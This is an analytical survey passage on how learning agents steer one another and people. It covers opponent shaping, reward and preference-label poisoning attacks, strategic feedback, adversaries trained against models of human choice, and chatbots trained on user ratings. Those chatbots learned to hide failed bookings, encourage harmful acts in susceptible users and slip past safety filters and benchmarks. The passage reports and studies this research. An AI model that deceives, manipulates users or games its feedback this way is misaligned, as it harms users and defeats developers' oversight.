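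Ward agreed that both problems were real. He suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling people as unsure of their own preferences, or as having preferences that change with time or context. He wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, but he thought that an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. He had found it hard to think of anything more robust.

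In the vaccine game, Shah's objection is strongest when the prior is false. An assistant that knows its human's θ is 0.8 can learn nothing more about it from the rival's human. But if the prior is true, she also prefers type one, and silencing her would gain nothing. If she prefers type two, the threat is worth 32 again once the assistant learns this.

The published paper lists further drawbacks. Influence may be worth more than observation, even with the prior. Some manipulation is also informative, because whether a person gives in to a threat reveals something about her preferences. And if the prior makes an assistant value information about other people, it may mistreat them in a different way, using them as an "information pump" and interrogating them for as much as it can get.

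### Can an observer still tell what the target wants?

The possibility of manipulation also makes it harder for everyone else to learn from the target. Ward's theorem that behaviour may then reveal nothing about the target's reward rests on two conditions, in which m(T) is the policy that an observer sees a target T follow:

1. The manipulator can make T follow any policy, so the observer sees m(T).
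2. The manipulator is indifferent about which target ends up with which policy, so m(T) stays the same if T changes.

The proof is that a different reward would change the target T but, by the second condition, not m(T), so the observer would see no difference.

A small example shows how much depends on full control. Suppose half of all people prefer type one, and a manipulator wants everyone to say so. It succeeds with a share s of those who prefer type two. When an observer hears a person name type one, the probability that she means it is

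1 / (1 + s)

If s is 1, this is 50%, and the answer carries no information. It rises to 67% if s is 0.5 and to 91% if s is 0.1. Anyone who still names type two must really prefer it. Ward acknowledges that the loss of information may be less extreme in practice, because a manipulator may not have full control.

His remark that the mere possibility of manipulation is enough holds for an observer who has no idea of the odds and must guard against the worst case, but it is too strong for one who can estimate them. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has manipulated the person, the same formula applies with s at 0.1, and an honest answer still raises her estimate from 50% to 91%.

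The second condition is also more demanding than the word "indifferent" suggests. Suppose a manipulator needs ten people out of twenty to name type one and doesn't care which ten. If persuasion takes any effort, it will leave alone those who already prefer type one, and their answers will still be informative. Ward covers this in a corollary. Without the second condition, an observer who knows how the manipulator assigns policies to targets can infer something about the targets' rewards, for example when some targets are easier to manipulate than others. If a manipulator made everyone name the type they didn't want, an observer who knew this could infer everyone's preference.

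In the vaccine game, the assistant makes its threat before it knows what the rival's human would say, so her silence reveals nothing about which type she wants. If the assistant knew her preference and threatened her only when she was about to name type two, her own assistant could work out from her silence that she wanted type two. Her assistant would then make 90 of that type, and the threat would fail.

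### Giving weight to another agent's payoff

The rival assistant in the vaccine game is wrong about what its human wants. An agent's goal can also move in another way, by coming to include the payoff of the agent it is playing against. Qiao and colleagues published a method based on this, Preference-Based Opponent Shaping (PBOS), in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025. With L₁ and L₂ for the two agents' original losses, the agents minimise

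agent 1: L₁ + c₁L₂

agent 2: L₂ + c₂L₁

The preference parameter c is zero for a selfish agent, positive for one that shows goodwill towards the other agent, and negative for one that is willing to accept a higher loss to hurt it. On the tandem bicycle, two riders with c at 1 reduce their combined force from 1 to 0.5, and each ends with a loss of −0.25, compared with 0 for selfish riders.

The agents learn their strategies with SOS and adjust c at the same time, but much more slowly. Qiao and colleagues considered letting each agent follow the slope of its own objective with respect to c, but warned that a hostile agent may then exploit the other's goodwill and become more hostile, while the friendly agent keeps trying to improve the relationship.

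Each agent therefore also estimates how the other's goodwill responds to its own. This estimate, K, compares recent changes in the two parameters. If agent 1 has been raising c₁ by 0.02 per step and agent 2 has been raising c₂ by 0.01, K₁ is 0.5. Agent 1 then takes into account that more goodwill on its part will bring half as much in return. Once the strategies have nearly settled, c₁ changes in proportion to

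K₁ × (1 − c₁c₂) × (∂L₁/∂θ₂)²

where θ₂ is again agent 2's policy. The last factor measures how much agent 1 is affected by what agent 2 does. If K₁ is positive, c₁ rises as long as c₁c₂ is below 1.

In the duopoly, this would lead the firms to the outcome that LOLA and SOS both missed. The firms start at 4 units each, with c at zero. Each firm's profit depends on the other's output, so both values of c rise. When the two values are equal, each firm sells 12/(3 + c) units. As c rises to 1, each firm's output falls from 4 to 3 and its profit rises from 16 to 18.

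When c₁c₂ reaches 1, the two agents' objectives are multiples of each other, so Qiao and colleagues call this case "Maximization of Cooperation". The shared objective can still favour one agent. If c₁ is 4 and c₂ is 1/4, both firms count firm 2's profit four times as heavily as firm 1's. Both objectives are then highest when firm 2 sells 6 units and firm 1 sells none, which gives firm 2 a profit of 36 and firm 1 nothing.

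In experiments, pairs of PBOS agents mostly learned goodwill. The table gives payoffs, which are the losses with the sign reversed.

| Game | c₁, c₂ learned | Payoffs with PBOS | Payoffs with SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.26 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.61, 0.65 | −1.00, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00 |
| Ultimatum game | 1.49, 1.40 | 5.66, 4.33 | 7.01, 2.81 |
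| Stackelberg leader game | 3.18, 2.05 | 3.00, 2.00 | 2.02, 0.97 |
| Stag Hunt | 9.26, 9.24 | 3.99, 3.99 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Matching pennies | −0.04, −0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

In the Ultimatum game, the first player proposes to split ten dollars either 5–5 or 8–2, and the second can reject the unequal offer, which leaves both with nothing. Measured by its original reward, the first player earned 1.35 less with PBOS than with SOS because its new preference made it more generous. When Qiao and colleagues instead fixed the parameters at 1 for the first player and −1 for the second, the players split the money equally. The second player gained from its own hostility, probably because a hostile player is more willing to reject an 8–2 offer.

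On the tandem bicycle, PBOS developed goodwill towards a LOLA agent, which exploited it, as warned. In Stag Hunt, PBOS became hostile towards LOLA and SOS agents and settled for hunting hare. Qiao and colleagues attribute such failures to the opponents' c staying at zero. An opponent that never returns goodwill gives PBOS nothing to learn from. PBOS also requires the opponent's losses and gradients, and it may not work with three or more players.

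### The duopoly with a changed preference

An unreciprocated preference can cost a firm far more than ordinary steering does. Suppose firm 2 comes to maximise its own profit plus c times firm 1's, while firm 1 remains a selfish naive learner. Firm 2's condition becomes

12 − x₁ − 2x₂ − c·x₁ = 0

and firm 1 still sells (12 − x₂)/2. Together these give x₁ = 12/(3 − c) and x₂ = 12(1 − c)/(3 − c).

| c | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
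|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.17 | 4.24 | 3.52 | 17.98 | 14.92 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 23.04 | 11.52 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

At c = 1, firm 2 cares only about the two firms' total profit. Every unit it sells lowers the price of firm 1's units, so it leaves the market and firm 1 collects the full monopoly profit. Firm 2 earns nothing under its original reward, although this is the best possible outcome under its new preference.

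Firm 1 could earn at most 18 by steering firm 2's behaviour, and this left firm 2 with 9. If firm 2 instead gives firm 1's profit a weight of 0.17, firm 1 earns almost the same and firm 2 keeps 14.92. A small change in preferences can therefore benefit the steering agent as much as the best steering of behaviour, while harming the target less. A larger change can benefit the steering agent up to twice as much.

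A change in what firm 2 wants also lasts longer than a change only in how much it sells. A selfish firm 2 that has learned to sell 3 units goes back to 4 if firm 1 goes back to 4. With c at 1, firm 2's best reply when firm 1 sells 4 is only 2, so nothing in the market will correct the change.

The first row of the table shows that a changed preference can also help the firm that has it. With c at −1, firm 2 tries to maximise its own profit minus firm 1's. It sells 6 units whatever firm 1 does, and firm 1 adapts by selling 3. Firm 2 therefore earns the Stackelberg leader's profit without planning for it. A rival that could set firm 2's preference would want firm 2 to be generous rather than spiteful.

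Firm 1 can't raise c just by choosing a quantity unless firm 2 runs something like PBOS. Otherwise, firm 1 would need access to whatever firm 2's program learns its goal from, such as ratings or comparisons from managers and customers.

### Corrupting the reward signal

In a poisoning attack, an adversary deliberately corrupts a learner's training data. Most work on the subject is about designing attacks or defences. Two papers at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 analyse when an attack can succeed and what it requires of the attacker.

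*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary that sees every state, action and reward, and can replace the reward before the learner receives it. The adversary tries to make the learner follow a particular policy. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. The learner plays T episodes and is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as T grows.

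They call an environment attackable if the adversary can make any such learner follow the chosen policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with total tampering that grows more slowly than T, so that the average per episode tends to zero. This is possible because the adversary tampers with rewards only when the learner strays from the chosen policy, which happens less and less often as the learner learns from the false rewards.

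Whether this works depends on how the rewards of different actions are related. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that the environment is attackable exactly when a quantity ε* is positive. This quantity is the largest margin by which a permitted set of weights can make the chosen policy better than every alternative, in all the states that policy visits, while leaving the policy's own rewards unchanged.

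Suppose the delivery robot learns one weight for a single feature, whose value is 1 for the river road and 0.5 for the high street, and the true weight is 1. An adversary wants the robot to take the high street but wants to change its rewards on only a few trips. The adversary must therefore leave the high street's reward at 0.5, because the robot will soon collect that reward on nearly every trip. But the robot can infer from a reward of 0.5 that the weight is 1, and so that the river road is worth 1. The margin is −0.5, and the robot resists an attack limited to a few trips. If it learned a separate reward for each road, the adversary could report 0 for the river road and would have to change the reward only on the few trips when the robot tried it.

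The structure of some environments thus protects the learner, even if it has no special defence. This protection holds only against low-budget attacks, and an adversary whose budget grows in proportion to T might still succeed. The proof for negative margins also covers only one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, so other learners may be easier to mislead in the same environment.

An adversary that doesn't know the environment has to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that, under several further assumptions, the total cost then grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, the total is 1,000 for 10,000 episodes, or an average of 0.1 per episode. For 100 million episodes, the average falls to 0.01.

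They tested the predictions on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. For each task they collected 100 environments that were vulnerable according to the theory and 100 that were robust, and ran up to 20,000 episodes in each. The attack achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable environments and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

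The classification applies to a simplified linear model that a neural network learned from each task, not to the task itself. Because that training is partly random, the same task could be classified as vulnerable in one run and robust in another, so a developer couldn't conclude from one favourable result that a task is safe.

### Reversing preference labels

An adversary who can corrupt comparisons between answers changes the learned reward more directly. Suppose a reward model learns from 100 comparisons between a polite answer and a blunt one, and people preferred the polite answer in 80 of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit scores the polite answer ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 higher. To make the scores equal, an adversary has to reverse 30 of the 80 labels, so that each answer wins 50 times. To put the blunt answer ahead by 1.39, the adversary has to reverse 60.

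*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) extends this kind of count to many features at once. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The adversary tries to make the trained policy match one it has chosen by reversing labels in a fixed dataset, but it can't add comparisons. The theory covers log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is. These are much simpler than a real language model.

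In this setting, reversing a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed amount, whatever the current policy is. A similar rule holds for reward models that are linear in their features. Let g be the gradient of the honest loss at the adversary's chosen policy, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull away from it. Each reversal can cancel at most 2β of this pull, where β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison. The adversary therefore needs at least

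(‖g‖ − ε) / 2β

reversals, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and ε is the error it will accept. The honest labels' pulls add up, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the number of reversals needed. The necessary share of labels stays about the same. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Nika and colleagues that an adversary who adds false comparisons must also add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

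Reversals also have to push in the right direction. Suppose the honest pull is ten times as strong as one reversal. Ten reversals may be enough if they all push the same way, but at least 100 are needed if their directions are all perpendicular to one another. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions that rule out any attack with K or fewer reversals. An attack may still be impossible when these conditions aren't met. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method can settle every large case quickly.

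Their main test on real data used 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They picked 7, defined the adversary's goal as the gradient shift from reversing them, and found that both of their methods could identify those 7. Retraining on the altered data produced a policy about 0.224 away from the honest one and 0.012 away from the one the adversary intended. Since the researchers built the goal to be reachable, the test gives little evidence about how often an adversary could reach a goal of its own.

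Other work from 2026 varies what the adversary and the learner know. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to reverse it, and can reverse labels only up to a fixed total. The learner gets only one label for each trajectory, so it can't expose a false label by asking again. A follow-up on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on the number of reversals but not which labels are false.

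The attacks in the two ICML papers require different amounts of corruption, largely because of timing. An adversary that corrupts rewards during training can respond to what the learner does and needs less corruption as the learner complies, whereas one that corrupts a finished dataset has to outweigh all the honest labels in advance. In both papers, the adversary has a policy it wants the learner to follow but no payoff of its own. Poisoning counts as hacking another agent's reward if the adversary also benefits from that policy.

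### When the feedback comes from interested parties

A person who supplies some of the feedback in a dataset can corrupt it without breaking into it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) observes that people who teach the same robot are in effect playing a game with each other, even if they act independently, because they all care about what the robot will do afterwards. In its model, people also receive a reward while they demonstrate a task, so a misleading demonstration can reduce the reward of the person who gives it. This loss weighs more heavily the more demonstrations she has to give.

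Suppose an assistant makes two types of vaccine for three people whose values of θ are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, and it acts on the average of their reports. If all three are honest, the average is 0.5, so the assistant makes 50 of each type and everyone gets a payoff of 50. If the third person reports 1, the average rises to 0.6, which is above the threshold of 5/9, so the assistant makes 90 of type one. Her payoff rises to 63, while the others get 36 each. The assistant has no reward of its own to lose, so the other two people bear the loss.

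Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such exaggeration can do almost unlimited damage to an existing training method that aims to maximise average welfare. In their example, one person who disagrees with everyone else gains a large influence on the result by greatly overstating how much she cares about a feature that matters to nobody.

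They also prove a limit on any remedy that makes training strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, a strategyproof method that learns from k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed person decide or choose between two fixed options. Letting one person decide fails when everyone else disagrees with that person, and choosing between two options fails when both are almost worthless to everybody.

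Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit approximately with a method based on medians, under extra assumptions about the available policies. With the three people above, acting on the median report would remove the third person's reason to exaggerate, because the median is 0.4 whether she reports 0.7 or 1. But the assistant would make 90 of type two, and the three people would get a total of 135. That is the same as when she lied, and 15 less than if the assistant had averaged honest reports.

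## People as the target

M-FOS learned to exploit other learners by training against thousands of simulated ones. Nobody can train an adversary against real people that way, because people are slow, expensive and can't be reset. But an adversary can train against a model of people and then play against real people, as Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

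For each game, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to predict each next choice, using data from people who had played without an adversary. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary controlled what the player received or saw, and earned its own reward when the player did what the researchers wanted. New participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk then played against the trained adversary. In two of the games, the network tracked each person's choices during play, and the adversary used this record to pick its next move.

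### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one side, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side and decide before each choice where to put them.

The network learned from 484 people. Another 157 then played against the adversary and chose the favoured side 70% of the time, although both sides had the same number of rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a value estimate for each option. The table shows how often each adversary's opponents chose the favoured side.

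| Adversary trained against | Model of Q-learning | Model of people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% | – |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Each adversary did much worse against the type of learner it hadn't trained on, so it must have exploited something specific to how its training opponents learn. The drop from 76.4% to 70% may come from differences between the two groups of participants. An adversary can also push people into situations missing from the original data, where the network predicts poorly.

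The adversary's main tactic was to "burn" the rewards it had to place on the other side by placing them when the participant was unlikely to choose that side, so she rarely saw them. Suppose she is 90% likely to choose left. If the adversary places ten rewards on the right at such moments, she will find one on average, compared with nine if they were on the left. In one simulation, the player tended to switch back after trying the other side and finding no reward. The adversary waited for such a try, then placed a reward there on the next trial, when the player was likely to have switched back. The adversary lost nothing by this, because the wasted rewards would have gone to the participant.

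*Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of this type of game, fits even smaller networks, with four hidden units, to people's choices. It finds that in the two-option game, the adversary significantly shifts the point where a person's preference would settle if the same outcome kept recurring, but only for unrewarded choices. This is consistent with the burning tactic, which works by making the other side look unrewarding. But another version of *Attractor Inversion* describes the adversary as reshaping the whole pattern of responses, so it's not clear whether the change is confined to unrewarded choices.

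The 70% figure measures what people chose, not how much they lost. Anyone who always picked the same side would have won 25 cents, whichever side it was, so preferring the favoured side didn't have to cost anything.

### Inattention and misplaced trust

The second game tested attention. Participants saw 350 images and had to press the space bar for "go" images, which made up 90% of the total, but not for "no-go" images. The adversary could change only the order of the images, and it didn't see how anyone responded. The network learned from 770 people. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors.

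People made more mistakes on no-go images late in the task, so the adversary put more of them there. It still spread some over the earlier part, probably because participants would have had to stay alert only briefly if all of them came at the end. The adversary exploited lapses of attention and didn't need people to learn anything wrong, so the result provides little evidence about steering someone's learning.

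The third game, which involved trust, comes closer. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The investor therefore gained if the trustee returned more than a third. People played the investor and earned a cent per unit, so someone who never invested would have left with $2 plus a small fee.

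Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random, and found that people generally invested more after a generous repayment. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee. They trained MAX to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, and FAIR to make the two players' total earnings equal.

MAX played 209 people and earned significantly more than either FAIR or the random trustee. It made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If an early investment was very small, it repaid up to 75% to encourage a larger one. Suppose an investor who gets 20 units each round sends 4, which are tripled to 12, and gets back 9, so she ends the round with 25. In the next round she sends all 20 and gets back 15 of the 60. Over the two rounds she has made 40 units, as much as if she had sent nothing, while the trustee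 has made 48. M-FOS similarly cooperated with a learner until the learner trusted it, then defected.

FAIR also used generous early repayments to build trust. An investor who sends fewer than 5 units ends up with more than the trustee even if she gets nothing back, so FAIR had to raise investments before it could equalise earnings. It played 155 people, and the gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with MAX or the random trustee. The same method of influencing people produced either a fair or an exploitative outcome, depending on the goal the researchers set.

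MAX profited from the way people adapted to its repayments, so two conditions for hacking another agent's reward, influence and gain, plausibly hold. The reported tests don't establish a further condition, loss to the investors, because they compare only the trustee's earnings and the gap between the players, without checking whether the investors earned less than they otherwise would have. The study also measured choices only within a short game, and didn't test whether people were more or less trusting afterwards.

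### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Those adversaries aimed to steer their targets. A system can also learn to steer people when its developers only want to satisfy them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found this with simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings companies receive from users.

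| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Encouragement of, for example, drug use, theft or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip, table or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
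| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training, although its earlier safety training had discouraged most of them. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

Real users would rarely all reward such replies, so in the first setting Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to harmful encouragement, while most preferred sound advice. The model also received notes on each user, including character traits. It learned to behave harmfully with the susceptible users and appropriately with the rest. In one example, a chef asked for help with his temper. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he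 should assert his dominance.

The model also learned to target susceptible users when its notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues had the notes give a favourite colour instead, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When both groups started with identical notes and messages, so that the model had to tell them apart from the conversation itself, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A user can therefore receive harmful advice because the model has mistaken her for someone who would welcome it.

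#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The first safeguard mixed standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, but they did make the model look safer on a toxicity benchmark, where a lower score is better. The original model scored 0.12, and the model trained on personal problems with added safety data scored 0.04. The model that targeted only 2% of users scored 0.10, so the benchmark would not have revealed its harmful behaviour either.

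The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tested four versions of this filter. The first three used a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. The fourth kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

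In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. When a user wanted a festival pass and worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. It didn't mention that the booking system had failed. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see such errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through.

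For personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The model still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through, and its behavior became more extreme than in those conversations.

#### Whose reward did the model hack?

As in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, this is ordinary reward hacking for the developers, who rewarded ratings instead of helpfulness, and steering for the user. When the system tells someone who is trying to quit smoking that a cigarette would do her good, it gets a better rating from her but leaves her worse off by her original goal.

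The experiment supports the first description better than the second, since no real person received the advice. The settings were also unrealistic in several ways, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies, but the study doesn't estimate how common such users are.

The model also didn't have to change what its users wanted. Williams and colleagues call its behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values. Their main conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas in Bob's case changing the user was worthwhile only over more than two steps. They tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The model found and used weaknesses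 that the simulated users already had. It is still unknown whether longer training would teach a model to create new ones.

### Changing people's ratings and beliefs

Experiments confirm that conversations with AI systems can change people's stated preferences. In a randomised trial with 233 participants, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared people's ratings of several options before and after they talked to an AI agent. Those who talked to a manipulative agent moved towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Agents given established manipulation strategies did no more harm than agents given only a hidden objective. This is fairly direct evidence of harmful influence, but people gave the second ratings straight after the conversation, and the changes may not last or affect their decisions.

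The largest recent experiments measured attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had a neutral chat with an AI system.

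| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research before the first study. During the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

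The AI systems' lead seems to come mostly from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems' replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

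Accuracy matters because honest persuasion usually leaves people better informed. The participants couldn't tell when persuasion was dishonest, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The study shows that AI systems can change people's views, but whether someone ends up worse off depends on what the systems say and who decides it.

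In the fourth study, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The participants kept less money, but a donation doesn't count as a loss here if the donor wanted to help.

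In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people rated their attitudes between 5 and 10 months after the conversations about policy. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation study, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

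So a single conversation of about 14 minutes can slightly change someone's political views for months. But an attitude to a policy combines beliefs about its effects with preferences about what matters, and the study didn't separate them. The researchers also hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and they leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Weeks of use and lasting preferences

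Neither these experiments nor the newer ones on repeated use show that an AI system changed a person's lasting preferences at their expense. The newer ones do suggest that using AI systems can make people want to use them more.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people shared their emotions with either an AI system or a human. Sharing with the AI system made them significantly more likely to choose AI over a human the next time. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but preferences shifted even among those who hadn't. For the people who hadn't chosen it, the preference for AI grew without a matching benefit, which is closer to steering than if it had grown because the support was good.

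These were single, structured conversations in a laboratory, and some participants may have chosen strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they asked for. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI system every day for a month. They randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters, other matters or whatever they liked. This design can show whether preferences shift with daily use. To show that a shift harmed people, the researchers would also have to measure whether people were worse off by the standards they held at the start, for instance because they had fewer of the friendships they had wanted at that time.

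*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI model sought or avoided a relationship with the user by adjusting the model's internal activity. Emotional conversations raised people's desire for future AI companionship by 7.5 percentage points more than the comparison conversations did. People who used the system repeatedly also wanted more of it afterwards than people who used it once, but the two groups came from separate studies and weren't assigned at random, so other differences between them could explain this.

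That study also tested behaviour, because people may misreport their own attachment. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI system. On average, those with a relationship-seeking system weren't significantly more likely to do so than those with a relationship-avoiding one. The self-reports are therefore stronger evidence than the behavioural test that people wanted more companionship.

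*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and points to a possible harm. Sycophantic systems flatter users and agree with them too readily. If people who talk to one come to find human interaction less rewarding, as the title states, they could lose something they valued while the company behind the system gains a more frequent user. But the study relied on people's own ratings, and a lower rating for human interaction doesn't mean that they saw their friends less or stopped wanting to see them.

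The study also can't easily show how far each person's preference moved. Before the first session, the researchers asked participants how they felt about AI chatbots in general compared with people. Each week after that, they asked about the particular chatbot the participant was using. Because the questions measured different things, the researchers did not use the first answers as a baseline. They could still compare people who had used different chatbots.

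## Measuring asymmetric influence

Influence on artificial agents is easier to measure than influence on people because researchers can rerun an experiment with a different partner and compare the results, though they still have to decide what to compare.

Influence is asymmetric when one agent affects another's learning or payoff more than the other affects its own. A measure of it needs a direction, because firm 1's effect on firm 2 can differ from firm 2's effect on firm 1. It also needs a stated baseline, because a payoff of 9 is a loss only relative to a higher payoff. It should separate influence from harm, since a good teacher strongly influences her pupils and leaves them better off. It should also distinguish changes in the target's behavior from changes in its preferences, because a changed preference may last after the steering stops.

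Most candidate measures began as rewards for training agents or as tools from other sciences. None meets all of these requirements by itself.

### Payoff changes

The simplest candidate is the change in each agent's payoff when a steering agent takes the place of a naive learner. In the notation of the conditions for hacking another agent's reward, this is

change for agent i = Vⁱ(a, θₐ) − Vⁱ(a₀, θ₀)

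where a₀ is what the naive learner does, a is what the steering agent does, and θ₀ and θₐ are what the target learns from each. Subtracting the payoffs of Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive pairs from those of their steered pairs gives these changes per round.

| Game | Steering agent | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +2.96 | −0.90 |
| Matching pennies | +1.02 | −1.02 |
| Chicken | +0.98 | −0.99 |
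| Stag Hunt | +2.66 | +2.66 |

The measure is directional, uses a baseline, and separates influence from harm. In Stag Hunt, for example, the steering agent completely changed its target's behaviour in most runs, but no agent was worse off.

The figures for Chicken are less reliable than they look. The baseline of 2.00 (95% confidence interval ±0.58 over ten runs) is an average of naive players who got 1 and others who got 3. A target that would have swerved anyway lost nothing to the steering agent, while one that would have gone straight lost 2. The average loss of 0.99 matches neither case, so reports of payoff changes should include the spread across runs.

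A payoff change also leaves out how the loss came about. If researchers can pit the steering agent against a target that learned from a naive partner, they can split the change in two:

direct effect = Vⁱ(a, θ₀) − Vⁱ(a₀, θ₀)

effect through learning = Vⁱ(a, θₐ) − Vⁱ(a, θ₀)

In the duopoly, when firm 1 raises its output from 4 units to 6, it earns 12 and firm 2 earns 8 until firm 2 adapts, after which they earn 18 and 9. One can work out the same split for ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma from the final payoffs. A target that had learned to defect every time would have earned about 1.10 against this steering agent, which would have earned 0.97.

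| | Steering agent, direct | Steering agent, through learning | Target, direct | Target, through learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeLLM, prisoner's dilemma | −0.03 | +2.99 | +0.10 | −1.00 |
| Duopoly, one steering firm | −4 | +6 | −8 | +1 |

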